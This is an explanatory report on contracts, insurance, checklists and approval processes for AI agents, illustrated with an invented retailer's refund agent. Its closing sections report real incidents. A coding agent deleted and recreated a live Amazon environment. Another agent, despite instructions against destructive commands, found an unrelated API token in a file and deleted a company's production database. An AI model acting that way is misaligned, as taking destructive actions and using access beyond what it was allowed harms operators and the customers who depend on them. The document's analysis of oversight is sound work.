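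An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and usually to handle the legal defence if someone sues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce promise to indemnify business customers against claims that the vendors' products infringe intellectual property, such as copyright. None makes the same promise for claims by people whom an agent has wrongly refused a refund or locked out of an account.

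This makes some sense, because the developer chose the training data and can defend one copyright argument on behalf of all its customers, but it can't predict whose refund an agent will refuse. Even the copyright promise has exceptions that matter for agents. Anthropic, for example, excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining its services with technology it didn't provide, and an agent usually combines a model with other companies' tools.

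Smaller vendors often promise less. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, compared AI vendors' contracts with ordinary online software contracts, using data from TermScout, a company that rates how fair technology contracts are. In the sample, 17% of the AI contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of the ordinary ones. A third of the AI vendors covered customers against intellectual property claims. Mack doesn't say how many AI contracts were in the sample, so these percentages are a rough guide.

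### Caps and excluded losses

A liability cap is a contractual limit on what one party can recover from another. Mack reports one in 88% of the AI contracts and 81% of the ordinary ones, so vendors didn't invent caps for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce all set theirs at the fees of the previous 12 months. They differ in what falls outside the cap:

- OpenAI's cap, in the May 2025 version, doesn't apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or indemnities. According to ConductAtlas, the current agreement is dated 1 January 2026 and still ties the cap to 12 months' spending.
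- Anthropic exempts only the indemnities.
- Salesforce exempts only the customer's duty to pay its fees, and counts only fees for the service that caused the problem.

A cap based on past fees is lowest just after launch, when the customer has the least experience with the agent. If the invented retailer paid $25,000 a month and the agent went wrong in the second month, the retailer might recover at most $50,000. Trial features can have even lower limits. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit the company's liability for a beta service to $1,000, so a vendor that builds a refund agent on one could recover very little from the developer if the service fails.

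Contracts also exclude certain kinds of loss altogether, typically lost profits and "indirect" or "consequential" damage. The invented retailer would argue that compensating its customers was a direct result of the agent's mistakes. The vendor would reply that it had contracted to supply software, and that what the retailer owes its customers is an indirect loss. If the vendor won, it would owe none of the $1.8 million, even though the claim was within the cap.

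### Terms that make the customer responsible

Newer terms deal with agents directly. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover the company's personal agents, called Dots, and related features. The customer decides what access and authority to give the agents and is "responsible for actions they take". The customer must also set suitable limits, review what the agents do and take responsibility for their purchases. ConductAtlas recorded these responsibilities as new on 30 September.

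Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, goes further in its terms for a product called Horizon. The agents can act in a customer's systems without a person reviewing each action. Actions that follow the customer's configuration are "deemed authorized by Customer", and any offer an agent makes counts as the customer's offer. If a Horizon agent promised a full refund for the broken $350 lamp, the shop could not claim that the promise was Sierra's.

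In the hypothetical retailer's case, a clause like Sierra's would settle the dispute over what the director's approval covered, but only between the retailer and the vendor. The engineer configured the agent to close suspected fraudsters' accounts, so under the contract the retailer would have authorized all 3,000 closures, even if nobody with the authority to approve them had done so.

Such a clause is reasonable when the operator chose the permissions, but harder to defend if the agent ignores them. Sierra's wording covers only actions that follow the configuration, and Sierra keeps its obligations for how the platform works. OpenAI's wording has no such limit, so a customer whose agent broke a clear instruction would have to rely on the warranty.

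Other companies put the duty to test and supervise on the customer. Intercom makes customers responsible for testing Fin's training before they set it live, and Anthropic leaves its customers to judge "where human review is appropriate". GitLaw's *Launching the Agentic MSA*, which offers a free contract template to companies that build agents, recommends that customers indemnify the vendor for "failing to maintain required human oversight". A retailer that signed such a term and then cut its reviewers' hours could have to pay the vendor's legal costs as well as its own.

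Customers should also check that the contract lets them carry out the oversight expected of them. Salesforce bars customers from accessing its services "for purposes of monitoring their availability, performance or functionality". The rule is probably aimed at competitors, but read literally, it could also cover a customer's own repeat tests. A customer that plans to run such tests should get written permission.

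### Splitting the $1.8 million

Suppose the vendor's contract with the retailer caps the vendor's liability at $300,000, the year's fees that the retailer paid in advance. The developer's contract with the vendor caps the developer's liability at $50,000. The retailer proves that the vendor breached their contract, the vendor proves the same against the developer, and no exclusion applies.

The retailer pays its customers $1.8 million and recovers $300,000 from the vendor, so it bears $1.5 million. The vendor recovers $50,000 from the developer and bears $250,000. In general, if the loss *L* is larger than the vendor's cap *V*, and *V* is larger than the developer's cap *D*, the retailer bears *L* − *V*, the vendor *V* − *D* and the developer *D*.

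The table shows how the split changes.

| Situation (invented figures) | Retailer bears | Vendor bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both caps hold | $1,500,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| A court voids the vendor's cap | $0 | $1,750,000 | $50,000 |
| A court voids the developer's cap | $1,500,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| A court voids both caps | $0 | $0 | $1,800,000 |
| The retailer caused the loss by changing the permissions | $1,800,000 | $0 | $0 |

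Voiding the cap on the developer's liability helps only the vendor. The retailer has no contract with the developer, and the vendor can't pass on more to the developer than it has to pay.

The last row is closest to what happened, because the retailer's own engineer connected the account-closing tool. If the vendor's documentation described an agent that handles refunds, the vendor broke no promise. The retailer might still prove that the model's misreading of gift orders contributed to the loss. If a court assigned 30% of the loss, or $540,000, to the vendor, the cap would reduce that to $300,000, and the retailer would again bear $1.5 million. Any vendor share above one sixth gives the same result, so whether the vendor was 20% or 80% at fault would not change how the loss is divided.

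The cap may have looked adequate at sign-off. In the acceptance record sketched earlier, the worst credible loss was $300,000, exactly a year's fees, but that figure included only refunds. If the director had known that the agent would close accounts, the retailer could have asked for a higher cap, perhaps in return for a higher price. A cap that covered $1.8 million would have had to equal six years' fees.

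### What a contract can't do

A contract binds only the parties to it. The 3,000 customers never agreed to the vendor's cap, so if they have their own legal claim against the vendor or the developer, the cap doesn't reduce it.

An indemnity can shift that cost back towards the operator, though. Under the May 2025 agreement, customers must cover OpenAI for third-party claims related to the applications they build, and the cap doesn't limit that duty. If the invented developer had the same clause and the shoppers won $1.8 million from it directly, it could demand the whole sum from the vendor. Courts tend to read such clauses narrowly when a company uses them to cover its own carelessness, but the vendor would still have to fight the case.

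Courts also won't enforce some limits on liability. California law governs Anthropic's and Salesforce's standard contracts with US customers, and it doesn't let a company use a contract to avoid liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In England, a business can't exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and courts can strike down unreasonable limits in standard terms. The EU's product liability directive stops companies from limiting an injured person's rights by contract, and the AI LEAD Act would restrict developers' power to limit their liability. None of these rules is certain to help the retailer, since courts generally let two businesses cap liability for a purely financial loss that neither intended.

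A contractual right to payment is worth only what the other side can pay. A start-up vendor with $40,000 in the bank cannot pay a $300,000 claim from its own funds, even if the contract's liability cap allows one that large. Many business contracts therefore require the vendor to carry insurance, and a retailer should ask whether the policy covers AI.

### Ordinary insurance and the 2026 exclusions

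A business usually buys several kinds of liability insurance, and the account closures fit awkwardly into all of them.

| Policy | What it typically covers | Would it pay for the closures? |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, and some other wrongs such as defamation | Probably not, because the customers lost only money |
| Cyber | Data breaches and attacks on computer systems | Probably not, because nobody broke in |
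| Professional, or errors and omissions | Financial losses from mistakes in a professional or technology service | Perhaps, if handling refunds counts as an insured service |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against managers personally | Not the customers' claims against the company, but perhaps a shareholder lawsuit over the loss |

Until recently, few of these policies mentioned AI. The law firm Fenwick notes that a cyber policy could still cover a data breach involving an AI system, and that a technology errors and omissions policy could cover faulty software. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. This leaves both sides unsure what they have agreed to, and insurers have started to remove the doubt, mostly by excluding AI.

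In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced three exclusions for general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which covers wrongs such as defamation.
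- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under a separate part of the cover, for products a company has sold and work it has finished.

All three exclusions apply to harm from generative AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-learning system "with the ability to create content or responses". That definition easily includes an agent built on a language model. The harm only has to be one "arising out of" the AI, a phrase that US courts often read broadly. If an agent in the invented retailer's warehouse sent a forklift to the wrong aisle and it crushed a visitor's foot, an ordinary general liability policy would probably cover the claim, but one with CG 40 47 probably wouldn't.

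The exclusions matter less for the refund agent, since general liability insurance was never likely to cover its customers' financial losses. An "absolute" AI exclusion from the insurer Berkley is more relevant to the sign-off, because it was written for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. According to Insurance Journal, it applies to the use or development of AI, the policyholder's procedures for AI, and breaches of the policyholder's legal duties over AI. A director sued for carelessly approving an agent could find that the directors' and officers' policy excludes the claim.

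The law firm Cohen Seglias explains in *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* that the ISO forms are optional, so each insurer decides whether to add them. Verisk, ISO's parent company, expected insurers to adopt them quickly, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. But in July, Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, had seen more insurers file to use them. She expected some form of AI exclusion to spread to most kinds of policy, but thought competition might lead some insurers to cover AI for an extra premium instead. She also said there was no leading case on how courts would interpret the exclusions.

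Before launch, an organization should check its insurance policy, because it can't tell from the news which rules apply to it. It should check again at renewal, when a new exclusion can remove cover for the agent even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Policies written for AI agents

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla first assesses a system, and the policy can pay if the system later performs worse than it did in the assessment. For example, it could pay if a customer-service bot's share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%.

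A policy like that suits gradual deterioration or a bad model update. It might not help the hypothetical retailer, whose loss came from a task nobody had assessed.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance to its standard for agents, AIUC-1. Sharing in the losses from agents that pass would give the company a financial reason to make the standard demanding, but it also earns more when more customers pass. It would help if insurers with no stake in certification relied on the standard too.

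### Can an insurer check the approval?

An insurer can ask to see the test results, the permission scope and the name of the signer. If it is not satisfied, it can charge more or refuse to insure the agent. That gives it some of the power of a forum in Bovens's sense. Unlike the retailer's own managers, the insurer gains nothing from an early launch.

A company that gives an insurer false answers can lose its cover. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The company agreed to give up the policy. The invented retailer could run the same risk if it told an insurer that every new power for its agent needed the director's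 signature, and its engineers then filed such changes as routine.

However, insurers usually ask their questions only once a year. An insurer that approved the refund agent before launch would have had no reason to ask about account closures three weeks later. The policy would have to require the retailer to report new tools before switching them on.

Insurance can also make a company less careful. In the earlier example, having staff confirm every account closure cost $20,000 a year and prevented an expected loss of $90,000. If a policy covered the whole loss at a fixed price, the retailer could save $20,000 by dropping the check. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, can reduce this problem. With a deductible of $500,000 and a 5% yearly chance of a mass closure, the retailer's own expected loss would be $25,000, so the check would still be worth paying for. A premium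 discount of more than $20,000 for keeping the check would also work.

Supporters of AI insurance hope that premiums will steer companies towards safer agents. To set those premiums, an insurer needs to know roughly how likely a loss is, and it has little data on this. Insurance Journal cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found a 978% rise in AI-related lawsuits from 2021 to 2025. But the two largest categories it listed were patent and copyright claims, at 11.9% and 11.2%. An insurer can't learn from such counts how often a refund agent locks out honest customers, or what that costs.

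An insurer would need years to build up its own claims experience. Suppose it covers 100 retailers for a year and none has a mass closure. That result is likely if each retailer's true yearly chance of a closure is 0.1%, but it would still happen about 13% of the time if the chance were 2%. At $1.8 million per closure, the expected yearly loss per retailer is $1,800 at the lower rate and $36,000 at the higher one. By the time the insurer could tell which rate was closer to the truth, most of the agents would probably run on different models.

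Shared models make the problem worse. If 500 insured retailers each have a 5% chance of a mass closure in a given year and the failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 25 claims a year, costing $45 million. If all 500 depend on one model and a faulty update sets off every closure together, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $900 million in the year of the faulty update. It can protect itself by setting a low limit on each policy or by excluding failures of the underlying model. Either would leave retailers to bear much of the loss they most needed to insure.

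## Whether checklists and signatures change behaviour

An insurer that gives the retailer a discount for keeping a safety check assumes that the check prevents losses. Organizations make the same assumption when they rely on change boards, risk acceptances and signed attestations. The best evidence on this comes from hospitals, which have used checklists for years and count deaths and infections carefully enough to see whether the checklists help.

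### Surgical checklists

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items confirm facts, such as the patient's identity and allergies, while others make people talk to each other by having everyone give their name and role and the surgeon describe the critical steps.

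Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tried the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients treated before its introduction with 3,955 treated after. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. At each hospital, a local investigator led the work, with support from management and information on where care was falling short.

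The study had no control group, and staff may have taken more care simply because they knew they were being studied. At one hospital, teams completed all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, might explain the fall, but so might chance.

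A larger test came when Ontario made hospitals publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, even though hospitals soon reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

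This result doesn't justify the common summary that "checklists don't work". If the fall in deaths was real, about 64 fewer patients died in those three months. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% increase, but not with a halving like the one in the WHO study. Ontario's patients also had less to gain, since about 61% of the operations didn't require a hospital stay.

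Later studies mostly favour the checklist, especially where hospitals did more than hand it out:

- In a Norwegian trial at two hospitals, surgical specialties adopted the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, a reduction in harm that Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019), in *Causal analysis of world health organizationʼs surgical safety checklist implementation quality*, call robust. The fall in deaths was too small to rule out chance.
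- In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years, while the rate at the state's other 44 hospitals rose from 3.5% to 3.71%, according to Mathias (2017). Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change*, describe a twelve-part programme led by both clinicians and executives at each hospital.
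- In Scotland, deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms after a national safety programme that included the checklist, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*.

The South Carolina hospitals volunteered, so they may have been improving anyway, and Scotland changed several things at once. The Norwegian trial is better evidence that the checklist itself can help, but it covered only two hospitals.

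### Infections in intensive care

A central line is a tube that doctors put into a large vein to deliver drugs or monitor a patient. Bacteria can follow it into the blood. In Michigan's Keystone project, Peter Pronovost and colleagues asked intensive-care units to follow five practices, including washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine and removing lines that patients no longer needed. Their 2006 paper, *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, reports that across 103 units, the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 days of central-line use after about a year and a half.

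The checklist was only one part of the project. A doctor and a nurse led the work in each unit, and the teams regularly saw their own infection rates. Staff could also stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. With the checklist alone, a nurse could have recorded the mistake but not stopped it.

England tried to repeat this success between 2009 and 2011 with a programme called Matching Michigan. Infections in adult units fell by 60%, but *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that units varied widely in how they detected and reported infections. A unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections.

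The English units joined the programme in stages, which allowed a comparison that Michigan's design didn't. Julian Bion and colleagues (2013), in *'Matching Michigan'*, found that infections were falling in units that hadn't yet started the programme, and that the decline didn't speed up after training. They concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend. English hospitals had been under government pressure to reduce infections for years.

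Without the comparison with those waiting units, England's results would have looked like a second success for the checklist. A similar trend could partly explain Michigan's result, though a later comparison by Allison Lipitz-Snyderman and colleagues (2011) found that deaths among older intensive-care patients fell more in Michigan than in the surrounding region.

Furuya, Dick and colleagues (2011), in *Central Line Bundle Implementation in US Intensive Care Units*, found lower infection rates only in intensive care units that had a written policy, monitored whether staff followed it, and reported that staff did so at least 95% of the time.

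### Ticked boxes and real checks

Hospital records can greatly overstate how much of a safety checklist teams complete. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched video of 45 operations in a Danish operating room and compared it with the patients' records. The records showed that teams had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed only 47%. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so they may have missed some silent checks. But in nine operations the team did not hold the final review at all, and most of those patients' records listed it as done.

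For *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024), Facey, Baxter and colleagues observed 51 operations at a large Canadian hospital subject to Ontario's reporting rules. Nurses often ticked every box before the first cut, including the box for the review at the end of the operation, which teams rarely held.

The nurses had understandable reasons. An empty box triggered an error alert weeks later, when nobody could remember the operation, and the alert might go to a nurse who hadn't been in the room. The form had a "no" option, but many nurses believed they couldn't use it, and one said the chart couldn't be completed without a "yes". Surgeons led the checklist, some of them were rude when questioned, and nurses had little power to make them stop.

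These observations date from 2017 to 2019, so they can't prove what happened in Ontario's hospitals in 2010. They do show how a hospital could report nearly perfect compliance without doing the checks. Staff will fill in the box if the hospital penalizes empty boxes and never looks at what happened in the room.

Better software alone won't fix the problem. In *Mining the Gap*, Turley and Brindle (2026) discuss a Belgian study of 212 procedures in which more experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the checklist. They argue that the rest of the team follows the surgeon's example. Staff probably also follow the example of an operations director who treats the questions before an agent's launch as a formality.

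### Signing first

In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly when they signed a declaration at the top, before starting, than at the bottom. Their evidence was two small laboratory experiments and a field study of 13,488 car insurance customers reporting their mileage. For several years, governments thought this was a cheap way to make signatures more effective.

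The original researchers later helped try to replicate the result. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 participants that found no effect from signing at the beginning. One of the six repeated an original experiment with 1,235 people instead of 101.

They also noticed that, before the insurance experiment began, cars in the group that would sign at the bottom had about 15,000 more miles on the odometer than cars in the other group, although random assignment should have made the averages nearly equal. In 2021, the research blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the mileage data, and the journal retracted the paper that September, according to Mazar (2023), a co-author.

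The failed result concerned where people sign. Whether a promise helps at all seems to depend on its wording. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* describes an online experiment in which 21,506 people played a game that rewarded tax evasion. Of the 21 honesty oaths tested, 10 raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and experts couldn't predict which would work best.

The problem with most sign-offs is too little checking, and even a good oath of honesty won't make a director ask for missing tests. Carlos Abarca, the TSB executive, didn't lie when he vouched for his supplier, but he hadn't checked enough.

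### Executive certification after Sarbanes-Oxley

The signatures that the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires from chief executives and finance chiefs carry the threat of prison, so they ought to have more effect than a signature on an insurance form. In *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou (2006) found that accounting was more cautious after certification became compulsory.

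Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies less often flattered their profits by adjusting estimates, for instance by assuming that fewer customers would fail to pay. Companies more often cut research or offered steep discounts just before the end of a quarter instead, and an executive can truthfully certify accounts that include those discounted sales.

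Nobody can credit either change to the signature alone, because the same law also tightened the oversight of auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls, and executives had just watched Enron collapse. The SEC provided a narrower test in the summer of 2002, when it ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent financial reports. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues (2007) found that investors barely reacted, while Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that banks' shares rose when their executives certified the reports. Both studies measured investors' beliefs, so they may not show whether accountants changed their behaviour.

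Certifying an agent could cause a problem similar to the shift from estimates to discounts. If the invented retailer's director must attest to an error rate below 0.5%, the team could meet the target by passing every difficult request to staff, which would make the certificate accurate without making the agent any better at its job.

### Expecting to explain a decision

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychologists' tests of what happens when people know they will have to justify themselves. They concluded that accountability makes people think harder only under fairly specific conditions. People have to learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they mustn't know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be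 more interested in how people reached the decision than in how it turned out.

In one of Tetlock's experiments, participants read evidence about a murder case, some with the incriminating evidence first and others with it last. People who didn't expect to explain their verdict, or who heard only afterwards that they would have to, gave too much weight to whatever came first. Those who knew from the start judged the evidence much the same in either order.

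When people know the opinion of those they must answer to, many move towards it. Once they have committed themselves, they tend to look for reasons why they were right. A signer whose chief executive has already announced the launch date knows which decision is wanted, and may lean towards approval. If an accident is later investigated, the signer may defend the approval at length and do very little new thinking about the agent.

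Accountability can also make judgement worse. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions of students' grades paid more attention to irrelevant details. Similarly, a nervous director could ask for 40 extra reports and spend less time on the important one.

Most of these experiments used students and low stakes, so they don't show how large the effect would be on a manager with a bonus at risk. But they suggest an easy improvement. Before the director sees the vendor's recommendation, the retailer could tell the director that a reviewer from another department, whose opinion the director doesn't know, will ask how the director reached the decision. The review should happen whether or not anything goes wrong.

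### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. Engineers had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before, and it should have identified that danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had compiled it for a Ministry of Defence team, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry team the impression that the job was complete. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports.

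The Nimrod had flown for over 30 years, and the people involved assumed it was safe. They treated the safety case as a way to document this. In Lerner and Tetlock's terms, everyone knew what the audience thought. An independent adviser was supposed to look at the evidence without assuming the answer, but its staff didn't do this, so it made little difference.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them much shorter. The new name would at least remind engineers to look for danger. The retailer's one-page acceptance record is short enough to read, but it could also become a formality if the agent ran well for a year and each renewal copied the last one.

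### Approving an agent's actions one by one

The most direct evidence about agents concerns individual actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents.

As with change boards, a high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. So Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue: people stop paying attention to what they approve.

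An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. For this kind of decision, adding a tired person to a decent filter does almost nothing. Testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic had a reason to favour this result because it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and people might look more carefully at a command that could destroy their own files. But Anthropic found that 62% of real users had either turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

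Experts who review AI output one item at a time can also do badly. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

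In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer errors if they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. This suggests that accountability may help with sign-offs too, although staying alert through 40,000 refund requests is harder than answering for accuracy over a short simulation.

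None of these studies tested a checklist for deploying agents, and there seems to be no published trial comparing organizations that used one with similar organizations that didn't. A director who approves one agent a year won't get as fatigued as a programmer approving the fiftieth command of the afternoon, but also won't get much practice. Any claim that a particular form will make agents safer, or that it is useless, is an extrapolation from surgery and software.

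### A checklist the retailer could test

The hospital studies and the experiments suggest trying a short checklist for the invented refund agent, which people go through aloud before launch and before the agent gets any new power. Each answer should be a name, a number or a document, because it's easy to tick a box without checking anything. The retailer can also decide in advance what would show that a feature isn't working.

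| Feature | At the invented retailer | Sign that it isn't working |
|---|---|---|
| Specific answers | "What can the agent do that nobody has tested?" | Answers match the previous form word for word |
| A local lead | The head of customer support runs the discussion | The lead sends a deputy or skips it |
| Power to stop | Any participant can delay the launch by a day | Nobody has used the power in a year, even in a drill |
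| Real use | An observer attends one discussion in five without warning | The form shows steps that the observer didn't see |
| Measured feedback | The team sees wrongful refusals and appeals every month | The figures get worse and nobody changes anything |
| Review of reasoning | Another department questions the director after every approval | The questions come only after accidents |

For the engineer's change, the obvious answer to the first question is that the agent can close accounts and nobody has tested that. But the request went through as routine, so nobody would have held the discussion. Keystone's nurses could stop the doctor at the bedside. The retailer could do the equivalent by keeping new tools switched off until the director approves them, which works even when nobody is watching.

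The retailer can test its reviewers by planting faults, which is a much better measure than counting completed forms. Suppose it slips 20 flawed change requests into the normal queue over a year, each for an untested power, and blocks them from taking effect. If reviewers must catch at least 14 to pass, those who catch 80% of such faults would fail about 9% of the time, and those who catch only half would pass about 6% of the time.

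Planting faults would also test whether staff should confirm every account closure. On the earlier estimates, that check saves more than it costs if it stops more than about 22% of mass closures. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but staff could catch a larger share of mass closures because each one gives them thousands of chances to notice.

Suppose staff normally reject 3% of proposed closures, and the system pauses all closures whenever they reject at least five in a batch of 50. At 20,000 closures a year, this rule would cause about seven needless pauses a year. If a fault made every proposed closure wrong and staff spotted just 13.6% of them, the first batch would trigger a pause about five times in six. The rule can therefore catch a widespread fault even when reviewers miss most of the errors, as long as they don't all make the same mistake. If gift orders look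 like fraud to the staff as well as to the agent, changing the batch size won't help.

A vendor or insurer with hundreds of customers could run a proper trial by introducing the checklist in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did. The trial should compare the share of planted faults that customers catch with and without the checklist, which would give an answer much sooner than counting disasters. Suppose 500 retailers took part for a year, half of them with the checklist, and the checklist cut the chance of a mass closure from 5% to 2.5%. On average, there would be about 12 closures without it and 6 with it, and chance could easily produce or erase a gap that small.

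## Where blame lands after an agent fails

Without a trial like that, real failures are the best evidence of what approval does for an agent. Between July 2025 and April 2026, three coding agents each deleted a live system or its data. Nobody appears to have approved any of the deletions, but in each case somebody had given the agent the access it needed.

### Amazon's Kiro agent

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells to customers and encourages its own developers to use. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let Kiro make changes to a live system, according to four insiders cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour disruption to a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS.

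Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that engineer. The engineers also went ahead without a second person's approval, which they would normally have needed. A senior employee described this outage and an earlier one as "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a public reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. The incident affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it.

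These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Both include an engineer with broad access, and Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, fits the employees' account. They disagree mainly over what to call the cause. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the deletion. But a colleague can't read an agent's steps in advance, as they could with a conventional script, because the agent hasn't chosen them yet.

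"User error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. If the engineer set up the role, the description is fair. If an administrator set it up months earlier and the engineer didn't know how much it allowed, the engineer made a smaller mistake than the phrase implies. Neither side has said publicly who configured the role.

Both sides also have reasons to favour their own version. Amazon sells Kiro, and some of its employees doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work while the company tracked progress towards a goal of 80% of developers using AI for coding every week.

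### PocketOS and the token for web domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, is a first-hand account of what followed.

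When one of its credentials didn't work, the agent looked for another and found an API token in an unrelated file. An API token is a string of characters that lets software give commands to a service. PocketOS had created this one to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted its data, but it also allowed its holder to delete stored data. The agent used it to delete the live database with a single command. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't prompt for confirmation. The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

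PocketOS had told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them, and Cursor advertised guardrails against such commands. Crane concluded that instructions to a model can't be the only layer of safety. For the same reason, IMDA advises removing access instead of relying on instructions.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that nothing had warned him. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest scope available. But he admitted that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick", and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) quotes a statement from Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blaming a "rogue customer AI".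 Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that online opinion turned against Crane.

By Sunday, Railway had recovered the data. Crane said it took 30 minutes once Cooper got involved. But the rental companies that used PocketOS had already spent Saturday handing over cars without records of who had booked them, while Crane rebuilt bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. These companies bore much of the loss, although they had no say in which agent PocketOS used or what it could access.

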